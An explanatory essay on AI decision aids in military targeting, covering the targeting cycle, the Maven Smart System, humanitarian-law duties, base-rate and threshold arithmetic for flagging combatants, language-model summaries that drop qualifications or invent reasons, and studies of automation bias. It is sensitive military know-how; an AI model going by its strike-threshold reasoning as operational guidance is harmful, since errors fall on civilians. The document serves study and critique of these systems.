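# Human judgement and responsibility in military decisions made with AI

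## What a military decision aid is and where it enters a decision

A military decision aid is software that sorts information, makes predictions, ranks options or recommends actions for a person who formally decides. Armed forces use it to search drone footage for vehicles, combine reports from many sensors on one map, propose targets and draft plans. Researchers usually call it a decision-support system, or AI-DSS when it uses artificial intelligence. The main disputes are over how much human judgement it can replace, who is responsible for a strike that kills the wrong people, and what commanders need to decide and understand before they rely on it.

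The US Department of Defense has been interested in computer assistance for command since at least the 1960s, according to an essay in E-International Relations (2022). In the 1980s its research agency, DARPA, ran a ten-year programme that aimed to build systems to help commanders make sense of a battle. The older aids mostly followed rules that a programmer had written. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the simple example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation. Newer aids use machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

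Armed forces want the newer decision aids because they have more data than their staff can read. Klaus writes in *Transcending weapon systems*, an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, that drones and other sensors deliver more reports than a command staff can process in time, and that software is supposed to produce a picture of the battlefield and a set of plans in a fraction of the time human planners need.

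### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision aid produces only information, such as a box drawn around a vehicle, a score, a list of buildings or a paragraph of text. Nothing happens to the vehicle or the buildings until somebody acts on that information.

International debate, including the talks at the United Nations, has dealt mostly with autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this has drawn attention away from uses of AI that may matter more. Klaus similarly thinks decision aids could have a larger effect than autonomous weapons, since they can shape decisions about where to send both weapons and soldiers.

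In practice, the line between decision aids and autonomous weapons is less firm. An armed force can use an aid to find a target and an autonomous weapon to strike it. And if a person approves every recommendation without examining it, the system is still formally a decision aid, but the person adds little beyond a delay. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn against the word "support", because it implies without evidence that the software improves the human's decision. The same caution applies to "aid", which describes the software's intended role rather than its effect.

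Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish three main functions of decision aids, which one system may combine. A descriptive aid organises and presents what sensors have recorded, such as every truck that visited a warehouse last week. A predictive aid estimates something that no sensor has recorded, such as the probability that the trucks will return tonight. A prescriptive aid recommends what to do. The closer an aid comes to prescribing, the more of the judgement its designers have built into the software before any officer looks at the case.

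### The targeting cycle, step by step

The targeting cycle runs from setting objectives, through finding, checking and approving a target, to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide the cycle differently, and a planned strike may take weeks while a strike on a moving vehicle takes minutes, but the work is much the same. Suppose, for example, that rockets keep falling on a town and a commander wants to stop them.

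The commander first sets the objective and the limits within which the staff must work. At this stage, planners can use an aid to simulate scenarios or predict how the enemy would respond to different plans. Little is public about such high-level uses. Most of the examples that Nadibaidze and colleagues found, up to September 2024, came from lower levels of command, where staffs look for particular targets and choose how to attack them.

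Next, analysts search for the launchers and whatever supplies them. Detection software scans drone video and satellite images and marks objects that resemble those it was trained to recognise. In the invented case, it marks a truck parked at a warehouse with long tubes on its bed.

Before a marked truck becomes a target, somebody has to establish what it is, who uses it and what happens in the warehouse. Analysts do this by combining the image with intercepted communications, location data and reports from people on the ground. Software that fuses these sources links the entries that seem to concern the same object. Ukraine's Delta, which puts reports from drones, satellites and other sources on a shared digital map, is a well-known system of this kind. Some aids also use a man's contacts in a network to predict whether he belongs to an armed group and how senior he is. This is a bigger step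 than recognising a truck in a picture, because membership has to be inferred from behaviour that may have an innocent explanation.

The staff then check the candidates, drop some and nominate others for attack. Ranking software puts the nominations in order of importance or urgency. This order affects the decision. If there are sixty nominations but only enough aircraft for five strikes, the officers will spend most of their attention on the top of the list, and a mistake higher up does more harm than the same mistake lower down.

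Once the warehouse is on the list, specialists match a weapon to it, a task that armed forces call weaponeering. An aid can compare munitions, estimate what each would do to the building and predict the harm to people nearby. Klaus points out that staffs already use basic computer tools to estimate collateral damage. He worries about how much more of the weighing AI could take over, and how far that would remove the commander from the people whose deaths are being estimated.

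The staff compare the possible plans (strike now, strike at night, wait for the truck to leave) and write a summary of the case. An aid can score the plans against one another, and a language model, an AI that generates text, can draft the summary. The summary goes to the approver, whose consent the staff need before they act on a recommendation. If the approver agrees to a strike, a crew carries it out.

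Finally, analysts assess the result, usually from new images, and the assessment feeds into the next round. They may use detection software here too. If the same software misidentified the building before the strike, its analysis of the rubble is a poor check on that identification.

Aids outside this cycle can also affect it. Software that schedules the transport of troops and munitions influences which attacks are possible on a given day, even though it does not choose targets. Officers often describe the whole process using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). Militaries hope that aids will let them complete the loop faster than their opponents.

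### Why approval is only part of the decision

The essay in E-International Relations argues that decisions are "process outputs", so changing the process changes the decision. It offers what it admits is a crude analogy with a recipe, in which a cook who uses chilli powder in place of nutmeg gets a different dinner, whoever eats it. The essay therefore rejects the idea that the decision is made at the moment when the approver says yes or no, which would mean that an aid leaves human control untouched as long as a person keeps the final say.

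US Army doctrine defines a decision point as a point in space and time at which the staff expect the commander to make a key decision. Before the operation, planners draw up a table of the events that will trigger the decision and the courses of action for each. During the operation, the staff watch incoming reports to see whether events meet the criteria. If software reads those reports and also helped draft the options, the commander still chooses freely among them, but the software has influenced what the options are and when the commander is asked to decide.

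The approver in the warehouse case is in a similar position. She sees one page with a photograph, a confidence score and an estimate of civilian deaths, and she can refuse. But she cannot use that page to notice a better target that the detection software missed, or to give weight to a family that the estimate left out. Much of the work has been done by the time she sees the page. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel carry out 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

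Commanders relied on other people's filtering long before AI, and a tired analyst can also leave a family out of an estimate, so an aid's influence on the options does not by itself show that human control has shrunk. But the approver may be less able to question the filter when it is an AI system. She can ask an analyst why he thinks the tubes are rockets, and he can tell her that he is guessing. A machine-learning system may offer no usable answer, and a flaw in it can recur in every case it handles, while one analyst's bad habit affects only his own cases. The approver's final say remains valuable, but mainly against errors that show up on the page or that she has the time and means to look for.

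### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, which the American data-analysis company Palantir built for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 for the narrow purpose of using image-recognition software to label what drone video showed. US drones in the Middle East were recording far more video than people could watch (more than four million hours by 2019). The software was in use by the end of 2017.

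Maven has since grown much larger. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, according to The News' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The same article, which draws on Reuters, describes a letter of March 9, 2026 in which Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable long-term funding. Feinberg wanted "AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy".

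Maven's uses now go well beyond targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland is buying it for its entire armed forces, under the name Saturn, for about $300 million over five years (TechRadar, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

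Maven takes in satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and its output includes points of military interest, possible targets and an order of priority among them. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That makes Maven a decision aid by the definitions above, but it does not show how much of the selecting humans do once the software has produced a list.

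The language model was added later, on top of the image analysis. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Maven contained prompts (written instructions to a language model) and workflows that developers had built with Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. People familiar with the system told the BBC, in a report reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that analysts found and organised images in Maven, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. So the model could influence both what staff proposed and how the proposal read to their superiors. The journalist McNamee, citing The Washington Post, wrote that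 Maven, with Claude inside it, supplied targeting and target priorities in real time during the US campaign against Iran in 2026.

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered a phase-out. Anthropic's objection to weapons that act without a person did not apply to Claude's work in Maven, where a person gives approval.

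It is mostly clear which models Maven uses now. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said in September that Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and that all the Maven work had moved away from Anthropic "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said in October that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The two accounts conflict less if that use took place outside Maven, but it is unclear from the BBC's report whether it did. The phase-out is now complete, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, who said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The exclusion still stood in mid-November while Anthropic challenged it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply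 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Preference and speed don't measure accuracy, and officers who had learned where one model tends to go wrong have to learn this again for the next.

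### Legal duties and kinds of responsibility

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on people who plan and decide on attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

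In the warehouse case, distinction depends on whether the building really holds rockets. Proportionality requires weighing the value of destroying them against the harm to the people who live next door. An aid can estimate the expected deaths, but the law has no formula for comparing deaths with rockets, so somebody still has to judge what counts as excessive. The duty to take precautions raises the question of whether there was time for another drone flight. The law assesses such choices by what the decision-makers could reasonably know and expect at the time. A decision aid therefore matters legally, even though it fires no weapons, because it supplies much of what they know.

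Suppose the tubes were water pipes and the strike killed the family. "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Causal responsibility belongs to everything that contributed to the deaths, including the software, the engineers, the analyst, the approver and the pilot. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew or should have found out and whether they could have acted otherwise. Klaus holds that aids may lack moral agency but still have a moral impact. Legal responsibility depends on rules about who must answer before a court or pay compensation. It can fall on a state as well as a person, and a criminal conviction normally requires proof of a guilty state of mind. The answers can differ, so an approver whose signature helped cause the deaths may be blameless if she checked everything she could, but her state may still owe reparation if the attack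 broke the law.

### Three positions

Some argue that decision aids make war more accurate and more humane, because software can go through more evidence than a staff can and may reveal civilians whom a hurried analyst would miss. Palantir now presents its targeting software as a form of civilian protection (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). As a vendor, it has an obvious interest in doing so, and some early evidence points the other way. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, and reported that civilian harm increased when US forces introduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that the software was the cause, because a campaign may become deadlier for other reasons, but it does put the burden of proof on those who claim a benefit.

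Critics answer that aids weaken the judgement they are supposed to assist. Klaus describes several ways this could happen. Staff may develop automation bias, relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. They may lose skills they no longer practise. And once fast decisions become the norm, an officer who wants to stop and check may face pressure from colleagues. If this is right, a person can keep the formal power to refuse but lose the ability to use it well.

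Others accept decision aids only under stated conditions. Klaus, despite his diagnosis, is one of them. He asks for ethical guidelines, continuous training in the limits of the systems, and an analysis of the risks instead of the assumption that AI is inevitable. Nadibaidze and colleagues also recommend practical guidance and training, together with international rules or standards. Most such conditions take time. An approver who examines the evidence behind each recommendation gives up some of the speed for which the armed force bought the software, and it is unclear how much checking would continue in a war where the other side is also trying to go faster.

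## How an aid produces a recommendation and how it goes wrong

How much an approver needs to check depends on how often the recommendations she gets are wrong, and why. In the warehouse case, a series of programs produced her one-page summary. A database supplied records and images. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, labelled the object on the truck a rocket launcher and gave the label a score above the threshold at which the staff treat a label as a positive identification. A ranking program then put the warehouse near the top of the list, and a language model wrote the page. An error in an early step can appear on that page as an established fact.

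### Old and missing records

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts without software like Maven spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven now does much of the gathering. At US Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

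A record that was accurate when an analyst entered it may be wrong by the time a planner uses it. A warehouse may have changed hands since the last report, or a family may have moved in next door. Military Times reports that an outdated record of this kind apparently led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. More feeds don't necessarily help, because three entries that agree may all come from the same old report.

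Other things never enter the database. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 guide for commanders from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that some opponents are better than others at avoiding collection or planting false data. One busy sensor can also flood the system with reports from a single area. A map built on such data will show the most activity where the sensors are, even if the enemy is elsewhere.

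### The classifier and its score

Developers train a classifier on many images that people have already labelled. The training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. The program then calculates how closely the patterns in a new image resemble those it learned for each category, so it can mistake water pipes on a truck for rocket tubes. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point compares this process to a child learning to tell car brands apart, and cautions that algorithms can exceed people at finding objects in bulk "but not necessarily in accuracy".

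Classifiers tend to fail in conditions that differ from their training data. CSET gives the example of a program that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It might not find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The US military had the same problem in 2022, when it began to pass information about Russian forces to Ukraine. The journalist Katrina Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, and that the staff had companies retrain them overnight on fresh satellite images. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps also saw an algorithm get worse when the weather changed. They could call the developers and have it improved, but such a failure is more dangerous when nobody notices it.

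Video adds another difficulty, because software that examines one frame at a time can detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next. The first Maven classifiers, which US forces tried out in Somalia, worked this way, so their marks flickered on the screen. They also marked far too much. Analysts soon stopped using them, according to Manson's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

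Other kinds of aid fail in other ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a face-recognition service with software that transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech. The face-recognition service may produce false matches and may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. The speech software raises few concerns about bias based on appearance, but it can flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers trained it on the wrong dialect. Learning to distrust one of these programs therefore teaches an officer little about the other.

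The classifier's score can also mislead. A score of 0.9 looks like a 90 percent probability, but it is one only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects with that score are what the label says. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence was 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general, who blamed the training data.

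### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a well-calibrated, carefully tested aid can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the base rate, the share of the population that has the property sought, is low.

In an invented example, a region has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 1 percent are combatants. The aid correctly flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

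| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The aid flags 58,500 people, of whom 9,000 are combatants. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 15 percent. Precision is this low because the 5 percent error rate applies to a group 99 times as large as the one the staff are looking for.

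A vendor could truthfully advertise this aid as 95 percent accurate, since it classifies 949,500 of the million people correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 99 percent accurate. A commander can therefore learn very little from a single accuracy figure unless she also knows the base rate and how the errors divide between missed combatants and wrongly flagged civilians.

If half of the population were combatants, the same aid would have a precision of about 95 percent. This helps explain why people planning for a war with China told Manson they would accept cruder algorithms in a stretch of sea that civilian ships had had time to leave than in a city. Almost every ship still there would be hostile, so even a program that could detect a ship but not identify it might be good enough. The argument depends on the civilian ships having left.

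Staff can also raise precision by requiring a second source to confirm each flag. If the second source has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it would also flag 8,100 combatants and 2,475 others among the 58,500 people already flagged. Precision would rise to about 77 percent, but another 900 combatants would be missed. The improvement will be much smaller if both sources rely on the same phone records, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

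An aid wrongly flags more people when it relies on features that many innocent people share. Wood and colleagues, drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe Israel's Lavender system as scoring individuals by their phone and messaging patterns, their social media connections and frequent changes of residence. People fleeing bombing also change residence often, so this feature can lead the system to flag them wrongly.

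### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold removes wrong flags but also some correct ones. Where to set it depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Let p be the probability that a flagged person really is a combatant, W the cost of a wrong strike and M the cost of missing a combatant. A strike is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost (the cost multiplied by the probability of incurring it) is (1 − p)W. The expected cost of holding fire is pM. Striking has the lower expected cost when

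(1 − p)W < pM.

Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), and therefore

p > W / (W + M).

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. It is 0.5 if the two are equally bad, and 0.99 if a wrong strike is 99 times as bad.

A staff can also run the calculation backwards, to find how much weight a decision to strike implies for each possible error. In the example above, a flag alone gives a probability of about 15 percent that the person is a combatant. A staff that struck on the flag alone would be acting as if missing a combatant were at least five and a half times as bad as killing someone by mistake. Few officers would defend that ratio, but they could apply it without ever writing it down.

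The ratio of W to M is a moral choice, whoever makes it, and test data can't determine it. If the commander doesn't choose the ratio, the engineer who sets the software's default does, perhaps only to get a good result on a test set.

The rule needs an accurate probability, so an officer who used the Air Force program's 90 percent would get a badly wrong answer. It also assumes that not striking means losing the target, when the staff can often send another drone to look again. Finally, it weighs a wrongful death and a missed opportunity on the same scale, and people dispute whether it should.

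The rule also doesn't settle proportionality, because p is only the probability that the target is what the aid indicates, and people next door may die even if the identification is right. One could count their deaths as an added harm of striking, C, which raises the threshold to (W + C) / (W + M). If C is larger than M, the threshold is above 1 and no degree of certainty about the target would justify the strike. But someone must still decide how much weight C gives those deaths, which leaves open the legal question of what counts as excessive.

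### Ranking and forecasts

Once a label passes the threshold, software compares it with the others. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, according to CSIS, a user selects a detected target and compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it. Any such ranking depends on the quantities in its formula and the weight the designers gave them. A strike ranked first by a formula that counts minutes and fuel can rank last under one that counts nearby residents.

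Ranking also tends to bring mistakes to the top. If scores contain some random error, cases scored too high by chance will be overrepresented among the highest scores. The precision of the whole list is therefore a poor guide to the precision of its first five entries.

To rank by urgency, an aid also has to forecast. If the staff are deciding whether to strike the truck tonight because it may be gone tomorrow, the aid has to predict what the enemy will do. CSET separates such predictions from forecasts that rest on physical laws. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the physics is well understood and the data fit the task. Weather also has known physics and enormous records, but it is reliably predictable only about a week ahead. Human decisions follow no comparable laws, and an observer sees them only indirectly, in what people do and say.

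Some uncertainty will remain however much data the software gets. CSET gives the example of a fair coin. After thousands of tosses, an observer can be very sure that heads comes up half the time and still be unable to predict the next toss. An enemy is harder to predict than a coin, because he can find out what the software predicts and do something else. Rare events also provide little data for predictions. For example, there may be at most a few hundred uprisings on record.

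Armed forces have tried to predict enemy actions. *Raven Sentry*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes an aid of that name that was meant to predict where attacks in Afghanistan would occur. Such a forecast can help people decide where to look. CSET similarly says that planners still find older campaign models helpful for structuring a decision and challenging assumptions, even though researchers have adequately validated very few of the models that aren't based on physics. The danger is that a forecast such as "the launcher will probably return" will be presented to the approver as a reason to strike now.

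### The written summary

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word, and plausible text can be false. The model may invent a source or a detail. It may also leave out a qualification, so that an analyst's "tubes consistent with rockets" becomes "rockets". An analyst who knows the case might catch such errors, but the approver, who sees only the summary, probably won't. CSET argues that a summarising tool suitable for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what is missing.

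A language model asked why the warehouse is a target will give reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. The label may have come from an image classifier whose workings the language model cannot inspect. CSET reports that the invented reasons tend to match what the user expects, and that such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. This matters when the text has legal weight, because a justification written to fit a decision is poor evidence that the decision was lawful. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to draft a legal justification for each strike in the opening phase of the 2026 war with Iran.

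Developers can instruct a model to check its answer before showing it. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) of NPR that she had heard errors can be controlled rather well, and that she thought this claim needed continual testing. A model may repeat its mistake when it checks its own answer, so comparing each sentence with the original report is more reliable.

### What is known about Maven's performance

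More than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Yet during one live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. An aid whose detections are mostly wrong can still help people who treat them as places to look.

Military Times attributes the most commonly cited figures on Maven's accuracy to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are a reason not to treat Maven's labels as findings, but they don't give its precision, because "60 percent correct" doesn't separate objects the software missed from objects it mislabelled. They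 also compare software with people on the same images, while much of the software's value lies in images that nobody would otherwise examine. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

The 60 percent figure is now a poor guide to Maven's accuracy, and no newer public figure has replaced it. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also drawn up formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them in Maven. Accreditation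 shows that somebody tested the model, but an outsider would need the results to judge its accuracy. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran.

There is much more public information about speed. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the NGA's director said that a targeting cell in one exercise had cut its time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. GZERO Media (2026) summarises Manson's reporting that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Processing more targets a day produces more errors unless precision also improves. If 95 percent of nominations were right, 1,000 a day would include 50 wrong ones and 5,000 would include 250, and staff would have less time to find each of them. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing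 analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but its explainer supports the claim with productivity figures, which can't establish it.

The best-known of those figures comes from Probasco's 2024 study. Using Maven, roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises.

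This claim about efficiency is plausible, but it compares an exercise, in which units fired at practice targets, with a war in which the enemy hid and civilians were present. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell. Much of the saving also came from direct access to satellite data and from passing requests along digitally instead of by hand, so not all of it is evidence for AI.

Army leaders hope to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided that work equally and decided alone, each would have 72 seconds per target.

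### CSET's framework

CSET's guide offers commanders a framework for judging an aid, with questions under three headings: scope, data, and the interaction between people and machine.

An aid's scope is the set of tasks and conditions for which somebody has tested it. Users of a program that checks documents before an ally sees them can tell when they have left its narrow scope, but users of a chatbot that seems able to do anything can't. CSET is worried by early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, draft plans and send commands to vehicles, because users would probably use it for tasks that nobody had validated. Wood and colleagues add that a commander should ask about each system separately, because an objection to one kind of aid often doesn't apply to another. They also observe that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool may make exactly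 the same mistake, which is more serious in the nominating tool only because of what people do with the output. Maven contains both kinds of tool, so a single verdict on it would be of little use.

The framework's questions about data cover whether the training data support the aid's conclusions, how often the data are updated and what might be abnormal about them. A commander asking these questions about the warehouse would want to know the date of the last report on the building and whether the classifier's training data included examples of water pipes.

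The remaining heading covers the people and the software as one system, including the biases of both the users and the organisation. Because an aid saves labour, a headquarters may cut the staff who would have caught its errors. Because it is easy to use, people may use it for everything, although it may be best suited to extreme situations in which the commander accepts more risk. CSET points to the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a shipboard gun that can fire automatically. Crews switch on the automatic setting only under strict conditions and by a fixed protocol.

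CSET wants similar rules for decision aids. Commanders would authorise an aid for a particular time, place and context, adjust its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change, and withdraw it when necessary. A threshold chosen for an empty stretch of sea would not then be reused in a town.

The framework sets no pass marks, and CSET acknowledges that commanders may not have access to information about how a system works, or may not understand it. It does recommend that units document the flaws they find and their users' mistakes. If units also counted the correct recommendations, they could calculate an aid's precision where they use it, which they cannot learn from a developer's test elsewhere.

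## How people respond to an aid's advice

A unit that knows its aid's precision still can't predict how many wrong strikes the aid will cause, because that also depends on what people do with the advice. In the warehouse case, even an inaccurate aid may do little harm if the approver catches most false labels, but if she approves whatever is on the page, every false label that reaches her leads to a strike.

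### Relying too much or too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, the over-reliance that Klaus warns about. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. In the warehouse case, an approver makes an error of commission if she orders a strike because the software mistook water pipes for rocket tubes. It is an error of omission if nobody looks for a family next door because the software marked no residents there.

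In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute automation bias to people's tendency to save mental effort. Accepting a ready-made answer is easier than working one out, and deferring to a machine may also lessen people's guilt if things go badly.

People show algorithm aversion when they reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative. They often use an algorithm less after they have seen it make an error. Rejecting good advice can be as dangerous as trusting an algorithm too much, for example if an officer ignores a correct warning that a building is full of civilians.

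Calibrated trust lies between the two. It is reliance that matches how reliable the aid is in the conditions at hand. It is hard to recognise from behaviour alone, because following advice that turns out to be wrong is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an officer can tell whether an object is a launcher 70 percent of the time, her software is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 34 times. The software will be right in 27 of those cases and the officer in 7. If she always defers to the software, she will abandon a correct answer 7 times, and an experimenter might record 7 instances of automation bias. If she always trusts herself, she will reject a correct answer 27 times.

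If the software is right only half the time, she should do the reverse. She and the software will disagree in 50 cases, and she will be right in 35 of them. So to judge whether people rely too much on an aid, we need to know how good its advice was and what they could have known about its quality.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries, published in 2024 as *Bending the automation bias curve*. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft under a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds, with some of these features obscured.

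Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They also read either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested and trained.

Reliance on the advice varied unevenly with people's knowledge and experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the comparison holds, a little familiarity with AI may make people rely on it more before further knowledge makes them careful. But the evidence about knowledgeable people is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

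In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets could plausibly have done worse by relying too heavily on AI, because speed matters in war and few future officers know the technology's limits. They could also have done better if their training had made them more careful.

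The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The counts below come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI recommendation | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Model's estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

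The two sets of percentages differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds by design, so counting only those rounds roughly doubles the rates. Twenty out of 258 is 7.8 percent, and 143 out of 796 is 18.0 percent. These are close to the 8.3 and 18.2 percent that Kahn and colleagues estimated with a regression, a statistical model that also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The higher figures better measure how often wrong advice misled people.

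The table probably understates how likely people who start with the correct answer are to give it up. Some participants had already given the wrong answer when the AI recommended it, so they couldn't switch to it.

The size of the cadets' advantage over the public is also uncertain, and it may be very large or fairly modest. The regression estimates the cadets' odds of following wrong advice (the chance that they follow it divided by the chance that they don't) at about 39 percent of the public's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 19 to 81 percent.

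### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. The counts don't support their conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice.

This analysis seems to include every easier round with AI advice, although the paper says it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four in nine of those should have included AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds. The paper reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560 rounds, and the paper reports 1,592.

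If so, the paper counted a cadet as averse to algorithms even when the cadet correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. The numbers are hard to explain otherwise. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the paper records 229 rejections. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds, but their first answers were right 77 percent of the time.

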